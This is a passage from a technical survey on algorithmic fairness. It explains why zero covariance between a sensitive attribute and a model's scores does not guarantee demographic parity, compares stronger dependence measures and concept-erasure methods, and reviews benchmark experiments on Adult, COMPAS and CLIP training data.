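Merging classes can also expose a disparity that the class-by-class measure understates. Suppose an employer awards grades from A to D. In one group, 35% get an A, 35% a B, 15% a C and 15% a D. In the other group, the shares are 15%, 15%, 35% and 35%. The gap for each grade is 0.2, but 70% of the first group and 30% of the second get an A or a B.

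## Proofs and counterexamples for continuous scores and attributes

Many models produce a score, which a bank or hospital turns into a decision by setting a threshold. If the sensitive attribute s is binary and y is a score, the covariance is still p(1 − p) times the difference between the groups' average scores. Zero covariance therefore guarantees only that these averages are equal, and the share of each group above the threshold can still differ widely.

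### Equal means with unequal decisions

Suppose two groups of loan applicants are equal in size. Everyone in the group s = 1 scores 0.5. In the group s = 0, half score 0.1 and half score 0.9. Both groups average 0.5, so the covariance is zero, but the bank's decisions depend on where it sets the threshold:

| Threshold | Approved, s = 1 | Approved, s = 0 | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
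| 0.6 | 0% | 50% | −0.5 |

Equal mean scores put almost no limit on the gap between two groups' approval rates at a single threshold. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.59, while in the other group 59 out of 60 people score 0.6 and one scores 0. Both groups average 0.59. A bank that approves applicants with scores of 0.6 or above would reject the whole first group and approve about 98% of the second.

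*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (Lee, Antonio and colleagues, 2025) calls independence "strong demographic parity", but engineers often require only equal means. The most common way to build parity into training is to penalize the difference between the groups' average predictions, according to *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

### One condition for every threshold

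Asking a yes/no question about the score at every threshold closes the loophole. For each number t, let yₜ be 1 if the score is above t and 0 otherwise. The score is independent of a binary s exactly when every yₜ has zero covariance with s:

1. If the score is independent of s, then so is anything computed from it, including every yₜ. All the covariances are zero.
2. Conversely, suppose all the covariances are zero. Since yₜ and s are both binary, the same share of each group scores above t.
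3. The shares above every possible t determine a distribution completely. The groups therefore have the same distribution of scores, which is independence.

We can use the same questions to see why the ordinary covariance does not reveal the difference between the loan applicants. For a score between 0 and 1, the average score equals the share of people above t, averaged over all t from 0 to 1. The covariance of s with the score is therefore the covariance of s with yₜ, averaged over the same values of t. In the example, the covariance with yₜ is 0.125 for thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5, −0.125 for thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9, and zero elsewhere. The two ranges are equally long, so their contributions cancel and the covariance of s with the score is zero.

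In a sample with L distinct scores, only L − 1 thresholds matter. The largest gap at any threshold is called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, and it is 0.5 for the loan applicants.

The proof also works for weighted data, where each threshold adds one linear condition on the weights. Balancing a continuous label, such as income, would require many such conditions. *Constrained Reweighting of Distributions* instead chooses weights that bring the whole distribution of the data close to a target distribution. It measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far the values of one distribution must move to produce the other.

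### Parity above a chosen threshold

A hospital that monitors only high-risk patients has little reason to equalize the scores of healthy ones. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri, 2026) imposes parity only in the upper tail of the scores. The same share of each group must score above t, for every t at or above a chosen value α. This condition is equivalent to independence when α is very low and requires nothing when α is very high. If a bank never sets its lending threshold below α, tail parity guarantees equal approval rates across groups at every threshold it may use.

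Tail parity is weaker than independence and does not imply equal means. Suppose 20% of each group score 0.9, while the rest score 0.5 in one group and 0.1 in the other. Tail parity holds for α = 0.6, but the groups average 0.58 and 0.26. Equal means do not imply tail parity either, since the loan applicants have equal means but fail tail parity at 0.6. A covariance penalty would therefore push a model to change low scores that do not affect tail parity, and might still not equalize the high ones.

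Le Nhat and colleagues enforce the condition by adjusting the scores of a finished model. The user can fix the share of each group that should end up above α, say 20%. The method then does the following:

1. It finds each person's rank within their own group.
2. For people in the top 20%, it replaces the score with the average of the groups' scores at that rank, weighted by group size. If the person at the 90th percentile scores 0.7 in one group and 0.9 in the other, and the groups are equal in size, both get 0.8. It raises any average that falls below α to just above α.
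3. For everyone else, it keeps the original score but caps it at α.

This predictor's mean squared error can be made as close as desired to the smallest possible among all predictors that meet the condition. The user can also let the method choose the share that minimizes the error. The adjustment requires each person's group when the model is used, which may be unlawful in some settings. Lee and colleagues point out that insurers in the EU, for example, may not use gender to set a price.

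Le Nhat and colleagues also show that the largest expected gap exceeds α by at most a constant divided by the square root of the smallest group's size in the calibration data. Halving this bound therefore takes four times as many people from that group. The bound holds regardless of how poor the original model is. On data about law students, crime and house prices, lowering α reduced the overall Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap but increased the prediction error.

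### Continuous attributes

With a continuous sensitive attribute, as with three or more numbered groups, zero covariance does not even ensure equal mean scores. Let s be a customer's age, rescaled so that it is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let an insurer charge a premium of y = s². The youngest and oldest customers pay the most. The covariance is the mean of s³ minus the product of the means of s and s². The means of s and s³ are both zero because positive and negative values cancel. The covariance is therefore zero, even though age determines the premium. The same argument works for any distribution that is symmetric around zero and has a finite third moment. *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features* (2019) uses the evenly spread case to show that correlation can miss dependence.

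Dividing customers into young and old at the midpoint doesn't reveal the dependence, since both halves face the same distribution of premiums. Dividing them at s = 0.5 does, because everyone above that point pays more than 0.25, while only a third of the other customers do.

The threshold argument extends to this case if both variables are thresholded. If the indicators of s > a and y > t are uncorrelated for every a and t, then s and y are independent. *Maximal correlation under cardinality constraints* (2026) studies the highest possible correlation between a yes/no function of one variable and a yes/no function of the other. By the threshold argument, this "binary maximal correlation" is zero only if the variables are independent.

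### The Gaussian exception

Zero covariance does imply independence if s and y are jointly Gaussian, which means that every weighted sum of them follows a normal distribution (or is constant). If both have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, with ρ strictly between −1 and 1, their joint density is proportional to

exp( −(s² − 2ρsy + y²) / (2(1 − ρ²)) )

The variables appear together only in the term 2ρsy. If ρ = 0, the density splits into a function of s times a function of y, so the variables are independent.

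Two variables can each be normal and have zero covariance without being independent. Let s be normal with mean 0, and let y equal s or −s depending on a fair coin flip. Then y is also normal and its covariance with s is zero, but y always has the same absolute value as s. The exception for jointly normal variables does not apply to a comparison of two groups, because a variable with two values is not normal.

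*A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* (2022) cites a stronger result from 1941: transforming the variables in a jointly Gaussian pair cannot raise their correlation above |ρ|. The same is true of two binary variables, and *On the maximal correlation of some stochastic processes* connects the two cases with a proof that adds up many independent copies of a binary pair. By the central limit theorem, the totals approach a Gaussian pair with the same correlation.

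### Four measures that are zero only at independence

Without such an exception, an engineer who wants independence needs a measure that detects dependence of any shape. Researchers commonly use four such measures. In the formulas below, E is the average, s′ and y′ belong to a second person, and y″ belongs to a third, all drawn independently at random.

The maximal correlation, also called the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi or HGR correlation, is

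HGR = the largest possible E[f(s)g(y)]

over all functions f and g whose outputs have mean 0 and variance 1. Baharlouei, Beirami and colleagues (2019), in *Rényi Fair Inference*, use two formulas that avoid a search over functions. If both variables take finitely many values, HGR is the second-largest singular value of the matrix with entries P(s, y)/√(P(s)P(y)). If s is binary, HGR² is the share of the variance of s that the best prediction from y explains. For the loan applicants HGR is 1, because a score of 0.5 always means s = 1 and any other score means s = 0.

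*Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) gives a simpler upper bound on HGR² for discrete variables, the chi-squared divergence. For a sample, this is the chi-square statistic divided by the number of people. HGR² equals this bound if at least one variable is binary, because the matrix then has at most two non-zero singular values.

HGR is hard to estimate from continuous data. If everyone in a sample has a different score, some function of the score matches s perfectly, so the sample HGR is 1 even if score and group are independent in the population. Practical estimators therefore restrict the functions they consider, for example to polynomials or neural networks. *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression* (2025) reports that a neural-network estimator tends to overestimate the correlation.

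Distance covariance asks whether people who differ in s also tend to differ in y. Its square is

E[|s − s′| × |y − y′|] + E|s − s′| × E|y − y′| − 2E[|s − s′| × |y − y″|]

For a binary s, this equals four times the squared covariance of s with yₜ, summed over all thresholds. Squaring prevents positive and negative gaps from cancelling, so the value for the loan applicants is 0.05 instead of 0. But each squared covariance contains the factor p²(1 − p)², so the value is still small when one group is small. If the group s = 0 made up 1% of the applicants, the same scores would give about 0.00008.

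The calculation compares every pair of people, so the computation required grows with the square of the sample size. Lee and colleagues contrast this with an earlier kernel method, for which it grows with the cube. For several sensitive attributes, they compute the distance covariance between the prediction and all the attributes together, which is zero only when the prediction is jointly independent of them. They also tried a "joint" version that penalizes dependence among the attributes. That penalty may never reach zero, since no model can change how age relates to ethnicity, and they warn that it can make training unstable.

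The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, HSIC, replaces distances with measures of similarity called kernels:

E[k(s, s′)l(y, y′)] + E[k(s, s′)] × E[l(y, y′)] − 2E[k(s, s′)l(y, y″)]

With linear kernels, k(s, s′) = ss′ and l(y, y′) = yy′, HSIC reduces to the squared covariance and misses the same kinds of dependence. With a Gaussian kernel, exp(−(y − y′)²/(2σ²)), on both variables, it detects every kind of dependence. If s is binary, a linear kernel on s is enough, as long as y has a Gaussian kernel. Baharlouei and colleagues write in their introduction that HSIC captures only linear dependence, which is true of linear kernels but not in general. They later acknowledge that suitable kernels can solve the problem but require more computation.

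HSIC also depends on the bandwidth σ. With a linear kernel on s and a Gaussian kernel on the score, HSIC for the loan applicants is 0.077 at σ = 0.2 but 0.00007 at σ = 2. When σ is large compared with the distances between scores, the Gaussian kernel behaves almost like a linear one, so HSIC measures little more than covariance.

Mutual information is

the sum over all s and y of P(s, y) × log( P(s, y) / (P(s)P(y)) )

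with densities and an integral for continuous variables. For the loan applicants it is 1 bit, the most that any variable can reveal about two equally common groups. Estimating it requires the densities, which are usually unknown. Baharlouei and colleagues object that methods based on mutual information end up optimizing an approximation, and so offer no fairness guarantee even when the optimization succeeds.

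| Measure | Value for the loan applicants | Main difficulty in estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | 0 | None, but it misses the dependence |
| HGR | 1 | Search over functions, which can overfit |
| Distance covariance, squared | 0.05 | Comparison of all pairs |
| HSIC, σ = 0.2 | 0.077 | Comparison of all pairs, choice of kernel |
| Mutual information | 1 bit | Unknown densities |

All four measures are zero in the same cases, but their small values mean different things. The answer to any yes/no question about the score has an absolute correlation with s of at most HGR. If the groups are equal in size, the parity gap at any threshold is therefore at most HGR. Distance covariance gives no such limit. If everyone in one group scores 0.59 and everyone in an equally large group scores 0.61, the squared distance covariance is only 0.005, yet a threshold of 0.6 separates the groups completely.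 If the threshold may change, an engineer should also check the largest parity gap across thresholds directly.

### What zero covariance guarantees for a representation

A representation is usually a list of numbers that a model computes from a text or image. Removing the covariance between each of these numbers and the sensitive attribute is called linear erasure. It has a precise benefit. *LEACE* (2023) proves that for a categorical attribute the following conditions are equivalent:

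- Every number in the representation has zero covariance with every group indicator.
- Every group has the same average representation.
- No linear predictor of the attribute achieves a lower average loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function.

If the loss is convex and all groups have the same average representation, no linear predictor of the attribute can do better than the best constant. Replacing each person's prediction with the average prediction in their group cannot increase the average loss, because the loss is convex. For a linear predictor, a group's average prediction equals the prediction at the group's average representation. All groups share that representation, so the replacement gives everyone the same prediction.

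LEACE achieves this with the smallest mean squared change of any affine edit (a linear map plus a shift). It rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, removes the directions that correlate with the attribute, and reverses the rescaling. For a binary attribute, it removes at most one direction. The guarantee extends to a continuous attribute such as age only if the loss is squared error.

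The paper adds that every linear classifier on such a representation satisfies "statistical parity". Its definition requires only equal average outputs, and the output in the proof is a linear score, so the guarantee does not cover decisions made by applying a threshold to that score. If the representation is the loan applicants' single score, a threshold of 0.6 still approves 0% of one group and 50% of the other. Guessing each person's group from the same threshold is correct for 75% of people. This does not contradict the theorem, because the share of wrong guesses is not a convex loss.

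*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) describes a larger leak. Suppose a representation has two independent numbers, each equally often 1 or −1, and s = 1 when their signs match. Both groups have an average of (0, 0), so linear erasure has nothing to remove, but the product of the two numbers reveals s. A linear classifier with four classes also reveals s if it assigns a different class to each combination of signs. It can do this because it chooses the class with the highest linear score, and that choice is not linear.

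Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that a yes/no linear classifier cannot leak the attribute, but their proof assumes that thresholded linear classifiers already fail to predict it. Zero covariance does not ensure this. In the example with two numbers, a classifier that outputs yes when their sum exceeds 1 accepts half of the group s = 1 and nobody else.

Several newer methods therefore attempt nonlinear erasure. Obliviator, described in *MANCE* (2026), applies many nonlinear functions to the representation and removes the combinations that best predict the attribute. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) instead matches the groups' densities, and reports settings in which a nonlinear predictor does little better than chance. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), three kinds of predictor recovered gender from erased biographies with an accuracy of 54.3% to 56.8%, compared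 with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. These results are encouraging, but a predictor's failure to recover the attribute does not prove independence. *LEACE* conjectures that no tractable method can stop every nonlinear predictor without damaging the data, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form.

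Even linear information can survive within subgroups. Let y be the label that a shared representation should help predict, and x one number in the representation. If x and s are uncorrelated among people with the same y, their overall covariance is

(average of x where y = 1 − average of x where y = 0) × covariance of s and y

If s and y are correlated, and x is uncorrelated with s within each class of y, then x is uncorrelated with s overall only when x has the same average in both classes. In that case, x is useless to a linear predictor of y. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that it is therefore impossible to remove linear information about s both overall and within each class while preserving linear information about y. They tested this on chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the diagnosis and the presence of a chest tube as the sensitive attribute. After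 linear erasure, the tube remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalizes the averages for patients with and without a tube within each diagnosis, and it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear models had lost.

### Whether a covariance limit extends to regression

Luo and colleagues guarantee, with high confidence, that any yes/no model built on their representation has a parity gap of at most ε. They state in a footnote that limiting the covariance between the sensitive attribute and the representation easily extends this guarantee to regression and to outcomes with more than two classes.

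The loan applicants' score is a counterexample to the claim that the covariance limit equalizes average outputs for every model. Taken as a representation, the score has zero covariance with s, but a regression model that outputs the score's distance from 0.5 gives everyone in the group s = 1 a value of 0 and everyone in the other group 0.4. The claim does hold for linear models.

For a binary s, the original guarantee already covers regression without the extra limit. If a model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, thresholding them at any t gives a yes/no model on the same representation, so its gap is at most ε. The difference between the groups' average outputs is the average of these gaps over t from 0 to 1, so it is also at most ε. For an outcome with several classes, predicting whether or not the class is k is also a yes/no model, so the same bound holds for each class.

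The guarantee therefore does extend, as the footnote claims, but the footnote limits the wrong covariance. It should limit the covariance of s with the yes/no output of the worst possible model, which their adversary already searches for. For a continuous attribute such as age, the adversary would also have to search over yes/no questions about age.

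## Benchmark experiments on correlation removal and stronger dependence penalties

Constructed examples prove that zero covariance can leave a large parity gap, but the size of the gap on real data has to be measured. Researchers usually train a classifier on a public dataset, apply a correction, and measure the parity gap and error rate on held-out data.

### Corrections before, during and after training

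In an appendix to *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues compared six corrections on a neural network with 128 hidden units. The two tasks were to predict high incomes from the 48,842 records of the Adult census data and to predict which of 30,000 credit card clients would default. Sex was the sensitive attribute in both.

The correlation remover shifts the input features until none correlates with sex. Reduce-to-binary alters the training labels, and M4 balances the training data. The reduction method retrains the classifier with changing costs for its errors until its decisions come close to parity. The threshold optimiser and its randomised version adjust the decisions of a finished classifier. The table gives gaps in percentage points and errors in per cent:

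| Correction | Acts on | Adult: gap | Adult: error | Credit: gap | Credit: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.6 | 14.5 | 2.1 | 17.5 |
| Correlation remover | inputs | 18.9 | 14.7 | 0.8 | 19.6 |
| Reduce-to-binary | labels | 8.3 | 15.4 | 0.9 | 28.8 |
| M4 | data balance | 9.1 | 15.6 | 1.2 | 17.9 |
| Reduction | classifier | 1.0 | 16.4 | 1.4 | 17.9 |
| Threshold optimiser | decisions | 0.9 | 19.9 | 0.7 | 18.3 |
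| Randomised threshold optimiser | decisions | 0.8 | 16.9 | 3.3 | 20.7 |

On Adult, removing the linear correlation from the inputs did not help, perhaps because a neural network could still recover sex from them. For a binary attribute, removing the covariance means shifting a feature so that both groups have the same average. Suppose a feature records whether someone works in construction, and is 1 for 20% of men and 2% of women and 0 for everyone else. Subtracting each group's average leaves men with a value of 0.8 or −0.2 and women with 0.98 or −0.02. The feature now has zero covariance with sex, yet its exact value reveals each person's sex. A linear predictor of sex gains nothing from it, but a neural network can learn to distinguish the four values. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues did not test whether their network did so.

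Removing all dependence on sex from the inputs would close the gap, but *Task-tailored Pre-processing* argues that this can reduce accuracy more than is necessary to make a model fair. A model uses only part of the information in its inputs, so the inputs may depend strongly on sex even if the predictions barely do.

Balancing the data roughly halved the gap on Adult. The remaining inputs still contained proxies for sex, so balanced labels did not produce balanced decisions. The reduction method, which constrains the decisions themselves, closed nearly all of the gap but added another 0.8 points of error. The threshold optimiser raised the error much more, to 19.9%. About 24% of the people in Adult have high incomes, so a model that predicts a low income for everyone has an error of 24%. The threshold optimiser therefore lost roughly half of the network's advantage over that trivial model.

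The credit results look different because the untreated gap was only 2.1 points. Five of the six corrections brought it to between 0.7 and 1.4. The correlation remover reached 0.8, but its error rose by 2.1 points. About 22% of these clients defaulted, so a model that never predicts default has an error of about 22% and no gap. A correction can therefore shrink the gap by making the network predict fewer defaults, without removing any information about sex. Reduce-to-binary did worse than a model that never predicts default.

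The randomised threshold optimiser increased the gap on the credit data. Its target rate needs tuning, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used every method's default settings, so the result may be weak evidence about the algorithm. They included the methods that act on the classifier or its decisions for reference only, and concluded that M4 performs about as well as other methods that change the data.

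### Covariance with the distance to the decision boundary

The 2015 method of Zafar and colleagues limits the covariance between s and a person's signed distance from the decision boundary, not between s and the decision itself, so it can leave a large parity gap.

Suppose each group has ten people. In group s = 1, one person is 9 units inside the yes region and nine are 1 unit inside the no region. In group s = 0, five people are 1 unit inside the yes region and five are 1 unit inside the no region. The average signed distance is zero in both groups, so the covariance is zero. Yet 10% of the first group and 50% of the second receive a yes.

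*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* treats this as a general problem with surrogate functions, the smooth functions that replace a yes/no decision during training. The true parity gap equals the gap between the groups' average surrogate values plus a remainder, and training reduces only the surrogate gap. Zafar and colleagues' covariance corresponds to using the distance from the decision boundary as the surrogate. This distance has no upper limit, so the remainder has none either. The paper credits Lohaus and colleagues (2020) with observing that a model can satisfy such a constraint perfectly and still violate parity.

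The paper trained logistic classifiers on three datasets and counted the people who were outliers in their distance from the boundary. Outliers made up 7.61% of people in Adult, 5.12% in the COMPAS data on reoffending and 0.82% in a bank marketing dataset. Almost all of them were on the yes side of the boundary, so they did not offset one another.

The paper's remedy is a sigmoid surrogate, 1/(1 + e^(−wd)), where d is the distance from the decision boundary and w controls the steepness. It stays between 0 and 1, so nobody can count for more than one decision. In the ten-person groups, the true gap is −0.4. The surrogate's gap is −0.16 with w = 1 and −0.39 with w = 5. A steeper curve approximates the true gap more closely but makes training harder, because it is almost flat for anyone not close to the boundary.

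The paper also states that the true gap is at most ε/2 + γ if every person's surrogate value is within γ of their actual decision, 1 or 0, and the surrogate's gap is at most ε. This bound cannot hold in general, because when γ is close to zero the two gaps almost coincide, so a true gap of nearly ε can satisfy the constraint. Bounding the remainder directly gives (ε + γ)/(1 − γ) instead. For ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.05, that is 0.074, compared with the paper's 0.06.

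In tests with linear classifiers on the three datasets, the adjustable sigmoid produced smaller parity gaps than three unbounded surrogates, including the distance itself, and its results varied less between runs. Another experiment rescaled the surrogate for one group after each round of training to cancel the remainder. This helped the unbounded surrogates but sometimes slightly worsened results for the bounded ones, which had little remainder to cancel.

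### Equal average scores on census data

Predicted probabilities are bounded, so extreme values have less effect, but groups with equal averages can still have different distributions. *Retiring ΔDP* trained a network to predict employment from American census data, with a penalty on the difference between men's and women's average scores. The averages became nearly equal, but the distributions remained visibly different. The paper also shows an income model on similar data where men and women had almost the same average score but clearly different distributions.

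It proposes two replacement metrics:

- The area between the probability density curves, ABPC, adds up the absolute differences between the two groups' densities. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that do not overlap.
- The area between the cumulative curves, ABCC, adds up the absolute differences between the shares of each group that score below each threshold. For scores between 0 and 1, it equals the average absolute parity gap over all thresholds.

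ABCC and ABPC are both zero only if the groups have the same distribution of scores. The groups of loan applicants in the earlier example have equal average scores, but their ABCC is 0.4 and their ABPC, calculated with sums instead of areas, is 2.

The two metrics can disagree. If everyone in one group scores 0.59 and everyone in the other scores 0.61, ABPC is 2 but ABCC is only 0.02, even though a threshold of 0.6 completely separates the groups. An ABCC of zero guarantees parity at every threshold, but a small ABCC can still leave a large gap at some thresholds. Computing ABPC requires estimating the densities, and the estimate depends on how much the analyst smooths the data.

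*Retiring ΔDP* re-evaluates existing methods with these metrics and concludes that earlier work underestimated the tension between parity and accuracy. This finding matters most where thresholds change, as in college admissions, where the number of places varies from year to year. If the threshold is fixed, the ordinary parity gap of the decisions at that threshold is the right quantity to measure.

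### Penalties that detect every kind of dependence

If equal averages are not enough, one might expect stronger measures of dependence to work better as training penalties. Liu and colleagues tested several on a three-layer network, tuning the strength of each penalty by cross-validation. They also proposed a new penalty, the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence between the groups' score densities p and q:

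−log( (∫pq)² / (∫p² × ∫q²) )

It is zero only when the densities are the same. The table gives the results for sex on the Adult dataset, in per cent and percentage points. The last column compares the shares of female and male high earners that the model classifies correctly.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Parity gap | Gap in recognising high earners |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| Difference in average scores | 82.4 | 1.3 | 20.2 |
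| HSIC | 82.9 | 2.7 | 18.5 |
| Mutual information | 81.8 | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| Distance covariance | 82.3 | 4.8 | 12.4 |
| HGR | 80.1 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | 83.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

With two groups, penalising the difference in average scores amounts to decorrelation. On the Adult dataset, this penalty left a smaller demographic parity gap than every stronger dependence measure except mutual information. Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker results of Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi (HGR) maximal correlation to its neural estimator, which makes training noisy. They suggest that distance covariance, an average over pairs of people, is less closely tied to differences in the groups' rates of positive predictions.

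On COMPAS, however, decorrelation did worst, leaving gaps of 5.8 points between the sexes and 8.7 between racial groups. HSIC left gaps of 1.8 and 2.2 points, and Cauchy–Schwarz left 1.3 and 1.8. Liu and colleagues point to the dataset's small size of 6,172 people. They also trained on batches of 32, of whom about six would have been women, so each estimate of the difference in averages was very noisy. On a much larger census dataset, with batches of 4,096, decorrelation left gaps of 1.0 and 0.6 points, smaller than HSIC's.

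A single row of results also depends on how strong each penalty was, so Liu and colleagues varied the strengths and compared parity gaps at equal accuracy. This comparison is better evidence for their method than the table. On Adult, the gap rose abruptly at an accuracy of about 82% for penalties such as mutual information and the difference in averages, but not until about 85% for Cauchy–Schwarz.

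Their theoretical explanation is weaker. They prove that for normal distributions the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence never exceeds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, on which mutual information is based, and call this a tighter bound. But a limit on the smaller divergence does not keep the larger one below that limit. It is also unclear whether their parity gaps compare decisions or average scores, since they note that researchers use both and their formula fits either. If the gaps compare average scores, the decorrelation penalty had an advantage because it trains directly on the test measure.

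The last column of the table shows that decorrelation more than doubled the difference between women and men in the share of high earners the model correctly identified, which the parity gap does not measure. Fewer women than men in Adult have high incomes, so a model that predicts high incomes equally often for both sexes tends to identify a larger share of the high-earning women than of the high-earning men.

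Liu and colleagues also tried adversarial debiasing, which trains the classifier against a second model that predicts each person's sex. The gap averaged 16.3 points, about the same as with no correction, and varied widely between runs.

### Sex, ethnicity and age together

Lee and colleagues used distance covariance to penalise dependence on several attributes at once. They predicted reoffending in the COMPAS data, with sex, ethnicity (four categories) and age as both sensitive attributes and model inputs. In a preliminary test, they penalised only the difference between white and non-white defendants, and disparities remained between the sexes and among the four ethnic categories.

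The next table gives validation results, averaged over ten runs, for the version that treats all the attributes as one list. The prediction error is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The divergence compares the distribution of predictions in each subgroup with the overall distribution, and the last column shows how far apart the subgroups' average predictions are.

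| Penalty strength | Prediction error | Distance covariance | Divergence | Difference in averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2152 | 0.0133 | 0.194 | 0.344 |
| 10 | 0.2169 | 0.0008 | 0.050 | 0.223 |
| 20 | 0.2193 | 0.0005 | 0.032 | 0.166 |
| 80 | 0.2239 | 0.0004 | 0.021 | 0.088 |

At a penalty strength of 10, the distance covariance had fallen by 94%, but the difference in averages had fallen by only 35%. Raising the strength from 20 to 80 barely changed the distance covariance but nearly halved the difference in averages, so an engineer who watched only the distance covariance would have stopped raising the strength too early.

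Accuracy fell moderately. About 45% of defendants in COMPAS reoffended, so predicting 45% for everyone would give an error of about 0.248. The model lost about 5% of its improvement over that baseline at a penalty strength of 10, and about 27% at a strength of 80.

Lee and colleagues' joint version also penalizes dependence among the sensitive attributes themselves, and its penalty never fell below 0.006. At mild penalty strengths, the joint version reached the same divergence as the first version with slightly lower prediction error. Beyond a strength of 40, its divergence began to rise slightly. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest the first version when the penalty must be strong.

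### Representations tested against an adversary

A penalty on one model's output does not control the parity gap in other models built on the same data. Luo and colleagues tested whether their representations keep that gap within a chosen limit for any yes/no model.

The experiments compared the proposed method with six others on health records, Californian census data and the Adult dataset. For each limit on the gap, every method was trained on 20 randomly drawn training sets, and the gap was then measured on separate test data. The proposed method was allowed to exceed the limit at most 10% of the time. The tests included models for predicting the sensitive attribute itself, which is the hardest case.

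Luo and colleagues' method stayed within the limit in at least 90% of trials, and it found a solution at least 90% of the time. Most of the other methods failed more often on at least one dataset, especially when the limit was small or the model was trained to recover the sensitive attribute. Four of them met the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on test data for the same task. Luo and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because these methods estimate their bounds from their training data. FARE also met the limits reliably, but the gaps it could certify were often several times larger than the limit the user wanted.

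Twenty trials are too few to confirm a failure rate of 10%, since even a method with no failures could have a true failure rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. Some limits were also generous, ranging from 16 to 48 percentage points for marital status, which has five categories in the Californian data. And the guarantee assumes the best possible adversary, whereas the experiments used a trained network that might miss a dependence another model could find.

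### The same few datasets

Five of these six sets of experiments used Adult, which comes from the 1994 US census, and three used COMPAS, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent confirmations would be. Most comparisons treat sex as binary, and Liu and colleagues also reduce race to two groups, so the experiments rarely test attributes with many groups, where covariance is weakest.

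The numbers are not comparable across papers either. The untreated gap on Adult was 18.6 points for Alabdulmohsin and colleagues and 16.5 for Liu and colleagues, who used a larger network and a slightly smaller version of the data. Liu and colleagues also tuned each penalty, while Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used default settings. A difference of a point or two between methods from different papers is therefore not evidence that one method is better.

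### Which group has to change

A parity gap can close because one group's rate rises, the other's falls, or both. When an algorithm also tries to preserve accuracy, it tends to move the smaller group's rate towards the larger group's, because changing fewer people's decisions reduces accuracy less.

Suppose a model gives positive decisions to 50% of a majority of 800 people and 20% of a minority of 200. Raising the minority's rate to 50% changes 60 decisions, while lowering the majority's to 20% changes 240. If every change reduces accuracy by the same amount, the most accurate way to equalize the rates is to change only the minority's decisions. With a squared loss and a penalty on scores, both groups instead move to their weighted average, here 44%, so the minority rises 24 points and the majority falls 6.

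The Adult results of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues allow a rough check. They report the overall error and the plain average of the two sexes' errors. Men make up about two thirds of the dataset, so these two figures determine the error for each sex:

| Correction | Error, men | Error, women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 7% |
| M4 | 19% | 8% |
| Reduction | 19% | 10% |
| Randomised threshold optimiser | 18% | 15% |
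| Threshold optimiser | 18% | 23% |

The threshold optimiser left men's error almost unchanged but tripled women's, which rose by 16 points while the parity gap closed by about 18. These figures are consistent with the method raising women's rate of high-income predictions to men's, with nearly all the added predictions being wrong. This is an inference, because the paper does not report the rates for each sex. The effect on women's error is much weaker for the reduction method, which acts during training.

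Equal group sizes would remove the incentive, because moving either group would then increase the training loss equally. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* balanced the groups by duplicating members of the smaller one or discarding members of the larger one before training with a parity constraint. Parity gaps on unbalanced test data shrank, though accuracy sometimes fell. This resampling does not change the gap in the labels, so any benefit must come from how the constraint acts during training.

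The direction of the pull determines whether members of the minority gain or lose yes decisions. In the example, 60 of them gain one. If the minority had started with the higher rate, some of its members would have lost theirs by the same arithmetic.

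## Training experiments on models that learn from balanced data

Balancing the Adult census data only halved the parity gap of a small neural network. Two teams have studied more systematically whether a model's decisions are independent of s after training on data in which s and y are independent. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 image-text models on web data. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, used smaller tasks, mostly ones they constructed, so that they knew where any remaining dependence came from. Balancing usually reduced the dependence, but removed nearly all of it only in the simplest tasks.

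### One billion captioned images

A CLIP model has one network for images and another for text. Given an image and several captions, it assigns each caption a probability according to how well it matches the image. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained each of their CLIP models on one billion image-text pairs from WebLI, a Google collection of web images. The sensitive attribute was perceived gender and the outcomes were occupations. They compared three versions of the data:

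- The original data.
- Balanced data, in which M4 had evened out the shares of women and men and removed the correlations between gender and occupation.
- Data balanced with proxies, in which M4 had also decorrelated gender from 42 further items, such as briefcases, tools and helmets. A large language model suggested the list.

The experiments used models of two sizes, with three random seeds for each setup. For some models, the training data changed from one version to another after 10% or 90% of training.

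The first test measured the models' representation bias. The team compared the average probabilities that the models gave to the captions "man" and "woman" across 8,000 images from ImageNet, which mostly shows objects and animals. A model with no evidence about gender should favour neither. Balancing the data reduced the bias, but training on more of the original data did not. Adding proxies reduced it further, especially for models with large representations that had trained on many examples.

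This bias depended mostly on the last data a model was trained on, even when that data made up only 10% of training. A developer can therefore reduce the bias by fine-tuning a finished model on balanced data, but later training on ordinary web data can undo much of the benefit.

### Associations between gender and occupation

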